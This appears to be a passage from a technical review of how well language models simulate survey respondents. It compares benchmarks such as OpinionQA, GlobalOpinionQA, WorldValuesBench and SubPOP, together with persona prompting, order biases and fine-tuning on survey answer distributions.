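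Flat answers distort a benchmark's ranking of which groups a model represents best. Suppose one group splits 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent over four ordered answers, and another splits 55, 30, 10 and 5. A model that gives each answer an equal share scores 0.95 for the first group and 0.72 for the second on OpinionQA's alignment measure. If it does this on every question, it will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided, regardless of the text it was trained on.

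Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too. When they repeated the analysis on OpinionQA's polls and on about 2,300 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys, models seemed to match a group better the more evenly its answers were spread. This accounts for both the best and the worst matches. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and these groups have the most evenly spread answers within the income, ideology and religion categories. The over-65s and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent poorly, have the least evenly spread answers in their own categories.

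Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that letter and order biases might also explain why OpenAI's tuned models appeared to shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, but the case is weaker for these models. They did not rerun the opinion surveys on them because of the cost. Equal shares for each answer option also cannot explain why text-davinci-003's near-certain answers on contentious topics were so often the ones most liberals gave.

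Three other tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, were also exceptions. With the answer options in their original order, these models' scores did not follow how evenly each group's answers were spread. On the census questions, instruction tuning clearly brought answers closer to the population only in models above 70 billion parameters. The researchers still conclude that evenness explains apparent alignment across all their models and surveys. But the three exceptions were pretrained with the most computing power, so extending that conclusion to the much larger models of 2026 is risky.

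### Whole questionnaires

A model could match the share of people giving each answer to every question and still produce impossible people, such as a retired child. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore had models fill in the whole questionnaire, with their own earlier answers included in each new prompt. They generated 100,000 simulated people per model, or 500 for GPT-4, mixed them with equal numbers of real census records and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time for every model. With equal numbers of real and simulated records, 90 percent accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.80 between the two. The researchers give 0.9, which is higher than that accuracy proves.

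They repeated the test with a 2016 American election survey that Lisa Argyle and colleagues had used in their early case for simulated samples, and the classifier's accuracy exceeded 99 percent. The two results are compatible, because success at filling a gap in real data does not show that a model can replace the data. Argyle's team gave GPT-3 a real person's other answers and asked it to fill in the missing one, whereas the census team had models invent the whole person.

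### What changes when the model states percentages

The main census test used no persona, so a question like "What is this person's sex?" gave the model little information about the person. The researchers tried eight other prompts on the open models, including one that asked for answers as if from someone in a United States household, and the results held. They did not test whether describing an elderly widow, for example, would move the answers towards those of elderly widows. They also read every answer from token probabilities, which later work found to be a poor way to get predictions from instruction-tuned models.

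Meister and colleagues compared the ways of reading answers on OpinionQA, on an international opinion dataset and on a new survey about books. In the new survey, 346 people saw short summaries of some of 235 books and rated how likely they were to read each one. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers, so lower is better. Giving every answer option an equal share scores 0.363.

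| Model | Verbalised distribution | String of 30 letters | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |

GPT-4 did far worse than equal shares by one method and far better by another. The last column shows token probabilities after temperature scaling, which makes the distribution flatter or sharper by raising each probability to a fixed power and rescaling the results. Meister and colleagues chose the power that best fitted the human answers, so the column shows a best case. Even so, scaling helped Llama only a little.

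A simpler experiment shows that models can produce inaccurate distributions for reasons other than a lack of knowledge about people. Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities for heads and tails were often far from the stated odds. The results were much closer to those odds when the model wrote out percentages or a string of 30 flips.

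Hu and colleagues made the same comparison when they built SimBench. Every instruction-tuned model they tried scored higher when it wrote out the distribution of answers than when the distribution was read from its token probabilities. With token probabilities, many of these models scored far below a guess of equal shares for every answer option, while base models did reasonably well. A low score for a tuned model in the census study may therefore reflect the reading method more than the model's knowledge of Americans.

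These results answer only part of the objection, because models can still produce stereotypes when they state percentages. Meister and colleagues' scores average two kinds of prompt, one of which included the group's real answers to five similar questions. When given only a persona, the models exaggerated how much Democrats read. On average they predicted that 13 percent of Democrats would be "very unlikely" to read a given book and 25 percent "very likely", while the real figures were 33 and 12 percent.

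Asking models to verbalise a distribution of answers, instead of using their token probabilities, does not make them much better at picking the most popular answer. Liu and colleagues gave three open models national personas and scored their top answers on World Values Survey questions, with partial credit for near misses. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.813 with token probabilities and 0.791 with verbalised distributions, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.799 and 0.809. The advantage of verbalised distributions came from their spread, which was closer to that of people's answers. People's answers had an average normalised entropy of 0.77. When the models had no persona, the average was 0.83 to 0.87 for their verbalised distributions and 0.17 to 0.51 for their token probabilities.

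Verbalised distributions are thus slightly too flat, and flat predictions still flatter divided populations. This is how Mongolia came to rank beside Western countries in the results of Liu and colleagues. Subtracting the score of equal shares from the alignment score of OLMo-3.1-32B removes much of the illusion:

| | Mongolia | Myanmar | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B, no persona | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
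| Equal shares | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Difference | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.092 |

The model barely improves on guessing equal shares for Mongolia or Myanmar, but it clearly improves on that guess for the United States. Any benchmark that ranks groups could report this difference with almost no extra work.

Liu and colleagues instead propose a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models, the verbalised distribution's top answer matched the model's most probable answer 71.6 percent of the time, and the mixture raised this to 95.6 percent. But mixing also increased the average distance from human answers from 0.288 to 0.338, which removed much of the verbalised distribution's advantage over giving every answer an equal share. The mixture is therefore useful for describing how a model will answer, but not for getting the best prediction of a survey.

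### People have response biases too

Pollsters also worry about the order of answers, because people filling in a written questionnaire tend to favour options near the top. If models had similar biases, researchers might be able to use the models to find badly worded questions. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew's polls. The models were versions of Llama 2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5.

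Some pairs differed in ways known to change people's answers. One version might reverse the options, remove the middle one or begin with "Wouldn't you agree", which makes people more likely to say yes. Other pairs differed only in typing errors or jumbled letters, which people generally ignore. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each version and checked whether the answers shifted in the same direction as in studies of people.

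No model reproduced all five human biases, and every model reacted to at least some of the harmless errors. The base version of Llama 2 70B came closest to human behaviour, but typing errors or jumbled letters still changed its answers significantly in the tests for three of the five biases. The Llama 2 chat models, which were trained on human feedback, were less sensitive than the base models to the changes that sway people and more sensitive to the errors. Tjuatja and colleagues also found that how well a model matched human opinion distributions did not indicate whether it shared human response biases, so a good score on OpinionQA is no reason to trust a model's reaction to a draft questionnaire.

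### Order effects in 2026

Recent measurements show that order bias has shrunk in large models but has not gone away. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using four-option exam questions. They put the correct answer at A in every question, then repeated the test with B, C and D, and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. The table gives that gap in percentage points for English questions.

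| Model | Parameters | Immediate answer | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | not disclosed | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Increasing a model's size helps less consistently than reasoning does. When the models answered immediately, the 235-billion-parameter model had a larger gap than the 8-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune, based on DeepSeek's thinking mode. Language also matters. GPT-5.2's gap reached 20.8 points on Chinese questions, even with step-by-step prompting.

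Exam questions probably understate the problem for surveys, because a model that can identify the right answer can choose it wherever it is listed, and opinion questions have no right answer. There is less direct evidence from opinion questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) reversed the answer scales of World Values Survey questions for Phi-3-mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, and found that the model favoured later options. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the order of survey answers moved the study's summary measure only from 0.570 to 0.584, though individual answers could have changed in ways that cancelled out in the average.

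*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models also lean heavily towards yes on yes-or-no questions and others towards no, including models trained to reason. Its questions test logic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to polls, but these differences between models could easily be mistaken for differences of opinion.

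A benchmark that lists its answers in one fixed order may therefore still measure these habits. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, warns that neither step-by-step prompting nor telling a model that the order is random eliminates the bias. It considers shuffling the options the only workable remedy for models that return only text and that testers can reach only through a company's servers.

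## GlobalOpinionQA and the World Values Survey: countries as personas

A persona can name a country instead of a party or an age group. Researchers can use answers from international surveys to check which nations' opinions a model gives by default and whether naming another nation changes its answers. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic built the best-known dataset for this, GlobalOpinionQA, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*.

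### How GlobalOpinionQA compares a model with a country

GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, most of them about politics or particular countries. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The countries surveyed vary by question, so a country's score covers only the questions its people answered.

Durmus and colleagues read the model's answers from token probabilities and compare them with the shares of each country's respondents who chose each option:

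similarity = average over questions of [1 − D(P, Q)], with D(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)).

M is the average of the two distributions, and D is called the Jensen–Shannon distance. Unlike KL divergence, D can't become infinite, because M is above zero wherever either distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, D runs from 0 to 1. Like total variation distance, it ignores the order of the answers. It also penalizes flat predictions lightly. In the gun example from the first section, the overconfident model would score 0.55, while a prediction of equal shares would score 0.86.

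The study tested one Anthropic chat model. Its training text was mostly English, and the people who rated its answers during training were mainly North Americans. Durmus and colleagues asked it the questions in three ways.

With no persona, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers were often far more concentrated on one option than those of any population. When the question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model assigned a probability of 1.35 percent to the economy, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

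In the second condition, the prompt asked how someone from a named country would answer. The researchers tried six countries, and the model's answers generally became most similar to those of respondents from the named country.

In the third experiment, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish and then answered them. When asked in Russian, it still answered more like Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like Russians. Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, because native speakers rated samples of the translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5.

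### Right direction, wrong distance

Answers that are "most similar to Russia" are closer to Russia's than to any other country's, but they can still be far from what Russians said. When asked about sex between unmarried adults, about 31 percent of both Russians and Americans called it morally unacceptable. Without a persona, the model assigned that answer a probability of 0.8 percent. When prompted to answer as a Russian, it assigned 73.9 percent to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5 percent to "morally acceptable", which 42 percent of Russians chose. Naming the country raised the error on "unacceptable" from 30 points to 43. The model's justification was traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

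Other answers had the same flaw. By default, the model mostly agreed that people are better off in a free market. When asked to answer as a Turk, it mostly disagreed and cited surveys of Turkish opinion, but most of Pew's Turkish respondents had agreed. Naming the country did improve the answer to whether a government should be able to stop calls for violent protest. Answering as a Turk, the model said yes, as did 57 percent of Turkish respondents, but when asked the same question in Turkish, it defended free speech.

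These are selected examples from one early model, so they show that stereotyping happened but not how often. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) later found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of the scale, unlike the human data. A model can therefore caricature a country on a question about sexual morals but still make countries too similar on average across many questions.

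### WorldValuesBench: from countries to respondents

A persona that gives only a country leaves out individual attributes such as occupation. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the individual records of the World Values Survey. It turns 239 questions about values and 42 about the respondent's background into more than 20 million examples, each pairing one person's attributes with that person's answer to one question. It includes only questions whose answers have an order.

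Their own test uses only the first three questions from each of 12 topics. They grouped people by continent, education and whether they lived in a town or the countryside, then drew five respondents from each of the 46 groups that were large enough. The model receives one respondent's country, type of settlement and education, and must return a rating with a short explanation.

The model predicts one person at a time, but Zhao and colleagues score the distribution of its predictions. For each question, they rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1 and compute the Wasserstein distance between the 230 predictions and the 230 real answers. Swapping the predictions for a Nigerian and a Swede would not change this overall score. The table gives the average distance over the 36 questions, so lower is better.

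| Predictor | Without attributes | With attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Equal shares | 0.17 | – |

All four models are now old. The two larger ones seem to have made good use of the attributes, but adding attributes also varied the prompts, and that alone may have spread the answers out. Without attributes, the model answered the same prompt 230 times, so a confident model would mostly repeat one answer. Separating the two effects would require shuffling the attributes among the respondents.

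Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 came within 0.2 of the human distribution on 75 percent of questions, but by their own figures, giving every answer option an equal share would have done so on 64 percent. GPT-3.5 beat this equal-shares baseline on 18 questions, tied on two and lost on 16. It did best where people largely agree, such as on the importance of family, where its distance from the human distribution was 0.02, against 0.48 for equal shares.

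Researchers still use this set of 36 questions, for example to test culturally detailed personas in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026).

### A matched test of personas

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, February 2026) compares models' answers with and without personas, which WorldValuesBench does not do. It uses 2,596 American respondents from the World Values Survey and 31 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and elections. Two open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, answered each question twice for each respondent, once with a persona and once without.

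The persona listed sex, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. If the survey had no usable answer for an attribute, the researchers left out its line. The prompt without a persona had the same question and options. A third predictor picked an option at random.

They used two scores. One is the share of answers that match the respondent's exactly. The other gives partial credit on ordered scales,

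partial credit = 1 − |predicted position − true position| ÷ (number of options − 1),

and scores other questions as simply right or wrong.

| | Exact match | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 27.3% | 0.537 |
| Llama-2-13B, no persona | 37.0% | 0.621 |
| Llama-2-13B, persona | 36.6% | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B, no persona | 39.1% | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-4B, persona | 39.8% | 0.627 |

Both models clearly beat the random guesser, but the persona made almost no difference. None of the four changes was statistically significant.

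Random guessing is a weak baseline. Without a persona, a model has no information about the respondent, so it can do no better than always giving the most common American answer. A predictor that does this should therefore score at least 39.1 percent. Taday Morocho and colleagues don't report this predictor's score, but it might well beat Qwen3-4B with all eight attributes.

The averages could still hide groups for whom the persona worked. The next table gives the percentage of exact matches for some of them.

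| Group | Respondents | Llama, no persona | Llama, persona | Qwen, no persona | Qwen, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | about 510 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 38.5 |
| Medium income | about 1,600 | 37.9 | 36.7 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| Unemployed | 181 | 34.7 | 36.5 | 36.9 | 39.2 |
| Lower education | 45 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 36.1 |
| Higher education | about 1,150 | 38.4 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
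| Black | 206 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 36.8 |
| White | about 1,500 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 40.7 |

With both models, the persona improved predictions most for people with low incomes, little schooling or no job, whose answers the plain prompt had predicted least accurately. It made little or no difference for the larger groups, and with Llama it made predictions for them slightly worse. None of the gains in the table was significant, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

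The persona changed accuracy most in very small groups. For the four farm owners in the sample, it raised Qwen's exact matches from 34 to 40 percent and lowered Llama's from 41 to 39. The persona made little difference on most of the 31 questions, and a few accounted for most of the change. It increased exact matches for both models on the question about confidence in the United Nations.

Taday Morocho and colleagues' subgroup tests offer little support for the claim in their abstract that personas "in many cases" significantly degrade performance. They compared results with and without a persona for 46 groups, using two models and two scores, which gives 184 comparisons. Four differences were significant at the 5 percent level, fewer than the roughly nine expected by chance, and one of the four favoured the persona.

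The null result has a narrow scope. Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The eight attributes leave out party and ideology, which predict an American's opinions better than most demographic traits do. Neither of the published prompt templates mentions the United States, so the test did not measure the effect of naming a country. A benchmark should still include a matched prompt without a persona, because if the researchers had compared the persona only with random guessing, it would have appeared to add 9 to 12 points.

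### The objection that cultural alignment is unstable

A country ranking means little if a trivial change in the questionnaire can reorder it. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that much of what such tests measure comes from the design of the test. They examined five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Their most direct evidence comes from 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in each of 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. In one test they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". In another they asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. Each change significantly altered the answers of all five models. The shift was often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries' own answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

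A second experiment measured the values that models express in decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting styles, for example individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated them. Asking the models for reasons before the rating produced some of the largest shifts in preference, especially between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook. The role in the prompt (hiring manager, applicant or career coach) also mattered for some values. Changing the number of points on the scale and having the models rate letters singly instead of in pairs had smaller effects. Preferences about hierarchy hardly moved under any of the four changes.

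Adding a neutral option can make a model's apparent preferences disappear. Using forced choices between two outcomes, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they offered four options, none of them neutral. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The result therefore depends on the format, but this doesn't establish which format is right. A model might choose the neutral option because it has no preference or because its training favours the uncontroversial answer.

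Defenders of these benchmarks have a fairly good reply on order effects. A tester can average over different orders, as the census test did to correct for a preference for the letter A. Durmus and colleagues also shuffled GlobalOpinionQA's options, and their main conclusions stayed largely the same. Khan and colleagues measured individual answers, which can shift a good deal without changing the ranking of countries. But Durmus and colleagues checked only one model and give no figures, so the check needs repeating for each new model.

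Some changes in the second experiment weren't trivial either. The hiring manager in the prompt worked for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", while the applicant and the coach did not. A person given that description might also favour a forward-looking letter. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that people's judgments also change when they compare two things instead of rating each alone.

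Khan and colleagues also tested whether models can imitate a country when told to. With one prompt, models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries were from one another. With a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94. Because both ratios are above 1, another country's answers would on average have been closer to a country's real answers than those of a model imitating it.

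Two features of this test put the models at a disadvantage. The first prompt told the model to convince readers that its answer came from a "typical person" of that country, which is close to asking for a stereotype. Each model also gave a single answer per question, while a country's figure is presumably an average. In the invented gun example, the average answer is 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the most common answer is 0. A model that correctly gave every country's most common answer could still be farther from each average than the countries are from one another. Asking for a verbalised distribution would avoid this problem.

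Khan and colleagues also grouped countries by one or two cultural dimensions, and the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. This was as true of real national survey results as of the models' answers. The finding is a reason to distrust claims of cultural alignment based on a few questions, whether people or models answer them, but it is a weaker objection to a benchmark with 2,556 questions. Khan and colleagues say that their work does not show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid", and they recommend that researchers register their methods in advance.

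### Training on national survey data

When prompting reproduces a country's opinions poorly, a model can instead be trained on survey results, as Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They used World Values Survey results from 65 countries and trained seven open models on 46 of these countries and 150 questions. The training adjusted the probabilities of the answer letters to reduce their KL divergence from each country's real distribution. They then tested the models on new countries, new questions or both.

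Their most useful addition is a control that puts a randomly chosen wrong country in the test prompt. A model that has learned about particular countries should do much worse with the wrong one. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better. These scores aren't comparable with GlobalOpinionQA's, which use the square root of the divergence.

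| Test | Before training | Trained, wrong country | Trained, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Familiar questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| New questions, familiar countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| New questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

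Training raised this model's average score from 0.613 to 0.823, but a trained model given the wrong country still reached 0.786. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore did not depend on the country in the prompt. The model had learned how people in general distribute their answers across a survey question's options, which instruction-tuned models predict poorly when testers read their token probabilities. Llama-3-8B-Base started with a higher score and gained much less, and about half of its gain remained with the wrong country.

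Giving the model the correct country name improved its predictions by about 0.055 on questions seen in training, but by only 0.02 to 0.03 on new ones. This suggests that the model learned something about countries, but that less of it carried over to new questions. Training also improved predictions on a separate set of Pew questions. With or without training, all seven models predicted answers that differed less between countries than the real answers do, and Cao and colleagues advise against using such models to simulate surveys yet.

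In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, a smaller study from September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele show that training on one country can damage predictions for another. They asked models how important God is in a person's life, from 1 to 10, using 63 personas that combined sex, age group and education with a country (China, Slovakia or the United States). For each of two models, they then picked the five personas it predicted worst and trained it on those groups' most common answers to non-religious questions.

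For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the five personas were all American, and training cut the average Wasserstein distance between its predictions and their real answers by 16.8 percent. For Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, the five were all Chinese, and training made its predictions for them 13.9 percent worse. With only five personas, that change was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Among the other personas, Bielik's error rose by 50.2 percent for Chinese ones and fell by 10.4 percent for Slovak ones. Qwen's rose by 27.6 percent for the other Chinese personas and fell by 13.5 percent for Americans. Half of the Chinese respondents had answered 1, while 39 percent of Americans had answered 10. The simplest explanation is that both models drifted towards higher numbers, although one was trained on Americans and the other on Chinese respondents. A general drift would also produce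 Bielik's improvement, which Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute to knowledge of American culture carried over from other subjects.

Neither model changed significantly on average across the personas outside the training set, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Bielik's five worst personas were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterwards.

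## SubPOP: training on survey answers and testing on new surveys

Training a model on survey results is useful to pollsters only if it helps the model predict surveys that nobody has run yet. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP to test this. SubPOP covers groups within the United States, whereas Cao and colleagues had trained models on survey results from whole countries.

### The questions and the groups

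The training set has 3,229 multiple-choice questions from 53 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel, all between waves 61 and 132. Suh and colleagues left out the waves that make up OpinionQA to test on them. They dropped questions that had more than ten options or depended on an earlier answer, and had GPT-4o lightly reword the rest. For each question, SubPOP gives the weighted share of each answer in 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and people with incomes under $30,000. This makes about 70,000 pairs of a group and its distribution of answers to a question.

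The first test uses about 500 OpinionQA questions on which groups disagree. The second uses 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. To find duplicates, the researchers used software to compare the wording of training and OpinionQA questions, then inspected the closest pairs.

### Training on shares instead of single answers

Each training prompt puts a persona in OpinionQA's QA form before the survey question, and the model computes a probability for each answer letter. Training adjusts a small set of added weights, leaving the original model unchanged, to reduce the KL divergence from the first section between these probabilities and the group's real answer shares. The divergence is averaged over groups and questions. This is the "forward" version of KL, which weights each error by the human share, while the reverse version weights it by the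 model's own probability. Suppose 85 percent of a group say yes and 15 percent say no, but the model gives "no" only 0.1 percent. Forward KL is 0.61 and reverse KL is 0.16. If the model gives "no" zero probability, forward KL becomes infinite while reverse KL stays at 0.16, so only forward KL forces the model to give minority answers some probability.

A training step raises or lowers the model's score for an answer in proportion to the human share minus the model's share. In the invented gun example, it would lower the scores for "a great deal" and "a fair amount" by 20 and 15 units, and raise the scores for the two underestimated answers by 20 and 15.

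Training on the full distribution of each group's answers reduces error much more than training on only the most common answer. With a prompt and no training, Llama-2-7B had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.173 on OpinionQA. When Suh and colleagues trained it only on each group's most common answer, the distance fell only slightly, to 0.163. When they trained it on the share of each group that chose each answer, the distance fell to 0.106.

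### How much of the gap training closes

The table gives the average distances for Llama-3-70B, the largest of the four models. Lower is better.

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt without training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After training on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampling the human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

On OpinionQA, the floor and the human ceiling are 0.147 apart. The formula for a model's progress across that gap is

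share of the gap closed = (equal shares − model) ÷ (equal shares − human resampling).

The best prompt closes (0.178 − 0.138) ÷ 0.147, or about 27 percent, of the gap. Training closes (0.178 − 0.094) ÷ 0.147, or about 57 percent. On the General Social Survey, the best prompt closes 27 percent and training closes 64 percent.

Training helped the smaller models even more. On OpinionQA, the best prompts had closed only 3 to 17 percent of the gap for these models, while training closed 49 to 56 percent. Mistral-7B reached a distance of 0.096, almost the same as a model ten times its size. The SubPOP abstract reports a reduction in distance of up to 46 percent compared with the best alternatives, but the average distances in the paper for OpinionQA show reductions of 32 to 40 percent.

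The prompts in this comparison are weak by 2026 standards. They were given to base models, and most of them read the answers from token probabilities. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, instead asked Claude Opus 4.6 to state the percentage choosing each answer. They used 59 questions from OpinionQA's poll on economic inequality, for the whole public and six groups. The model's average distance was 0.267 steps, against 0.582 for giving every option an equal share. The questions had four options, so 0.267 steps is 0.089 on a scale from zero to one. The trained Llama-2-7B scored 0.087 on its questions from the same poll. The comparison is rough because the groups and questions differ. It also assumes that SubPOP's distances use the zero-to-one scale, as their size suggests, and Opus may have seen the poll's published results. Still, asking a large recent model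 for percentages seems to do about as well here as training a small, older one.

More survey data would improve predictions, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave three of the models 72 to 78 percent of the improvement they got from the full dataset. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07. At Pew's pace of about 20 waves a year, collecting that much would take more than 60 years, so some of it would have to come from other pollsters.

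### New topics, groups and survey organisations

Improvement varied by topic. None of the training waves was about guns, and the distance for Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA's gun poll fell by about a quarter, from 0.191 to 0.145. On trust in science it fell by two-thirds, from 0.159 to 0.053, perhaps because Pew had asked many questions about scientists during the pandemic. Familiarity doesn't fully explain the differences, since Mistral-7B improved only from 0.128 to 0.116 on privacy and surveillance, even though the training data included a poll about Americans and their personal data.

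Suh and colleagues also tested groups that were not in the training data, measuring how much training narrowed the gap between the untrained model and human resampling. For Llama-2-7B, training closed an average of 46.7 percent of this gap for the 22 groups in the training data and 43.1 percent for the others. Some of the new groups, such as "very liberal" people, closely resemble groups in the training data. Age is a better test because SubPOP has no age groups, and training closed an average of 44.7 percent of the gap for those groups.

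Gains were smaller for Orthodox Christians (30 percent) and for people whose race Pew records as "Other" (28 percent). The researchers suspect that "Other" combines people too different for the label to be informative. Hindus and Muslims were in the training data but still gained less than most groups (39 and 38 percent), probably because the training targets for such small groups were noisy.

The General Social Survey results show that the training carries over to another organisation's questions, at least for base models. Suh and colleagues also trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which nearly matched the trained base model on OpinionQA (0.109 against 0.106) but did worse than it on the General Social Survey (0.148 against 0.121).

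*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), an outside test, reported less encouraging results. It trained four models on SubPOP and had them answer for individual respondents. On a later Pew question about living standards, the average simulated answer was off by 45 percent, compared with 48 percent for models given demographic prompts but no SubPOP training. On another, about the Supreme Court, the errors were 33 and 31 percent. SubPOP training roughly doubled the error on a survey of calorie intake, but that is not really an opinion question. The Pew test also differed from SubPOP's own because its prompts could draw on 25 traits of one person instead of a single group label.

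Krsteski and colleagues then used 100 real answers to correct the simulated average, adding the mean difference between those answers and the simulated answers for the same people. This reduced the error to 3 or 4 percent, but the simulations made the estimate only 1 to 2 percent more precise than the 100 real answers alone would have. When few human answers are available, they advise using most of them for correction rather than training.

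### Why missing answers are easier than new questions

A model may also have to predict missing answers in a survey that people have already taken. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) does this for the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, using 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions, each reduced to two possible answers. The system represents each respondent, question and survey year as a list of 50 numbers. It learns the lists for respondents and years from the survey answers, and derives each question's list from its wording with Alpaca-7B, a small language model that is not trained further. A trained network then uses the three lists to estimate the probability that the person agrees.

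The researchers hid a tenth of the data in three ways. AUC, the score in the table, is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen "agree" answer above a randomly chosen "disagree" answer, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the system had to predict | AUC | National share within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers missing from the data | 0.868 | 92% |
| All answers to a question in one year | 0.862 | 74% |
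| All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 17.5% |

The language model adds little when only scattered answers are missing. Matrix factorisation, the kind of collaborative filtering described in the OpinionQA section, reads no text and scored 0.856. The language model's advantage was clearer when a whole year was missing. Matrix factorisation scored 0.807 there, and MICE, a standard statistical method that predicts each gap from the other answers, scored 0.727. (Elsewhere Kim and Lee give 0.829 for their system and 0.728 for matrix factorisation, so the size of the lead is uncertain.)

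For national trends, a simple curve fitted to a question's results in other years was slightly more accurate than the system, with an average error of 3.0 points against 3.8. But fitting a curve requires at least two earlier results, and 60 percent of the questions appeared in the survey only once.

Prompted models did worse than Kim and Lee's system at predicting missing answers. GPT-4o received ten of a person's other answers, chosen for their correlation with the missing one, and predicted 70.3 percent of missing answers correctly, against 78.7 percent for the system. On new questions, GPT-4o again scored 70.3 percent, while the system dropped to 67.2 percent. GPT-4o's score stayed the same because it never learned from other respondents' answers to the question. Its lead on new questions is partly artificial, however, because the correlations used to choose the ten answers can't be known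 for a question no one has answered.

The reason for the drop is clearest in matrix factorisation, which represents each person and each question as a separate list of numbers. If a single answer is missing, the system can estimate the person's list from their other answers and the question's list from other people's answers to it. It has to guess a new person's list from demographics, and a new question's list from its wording alone.

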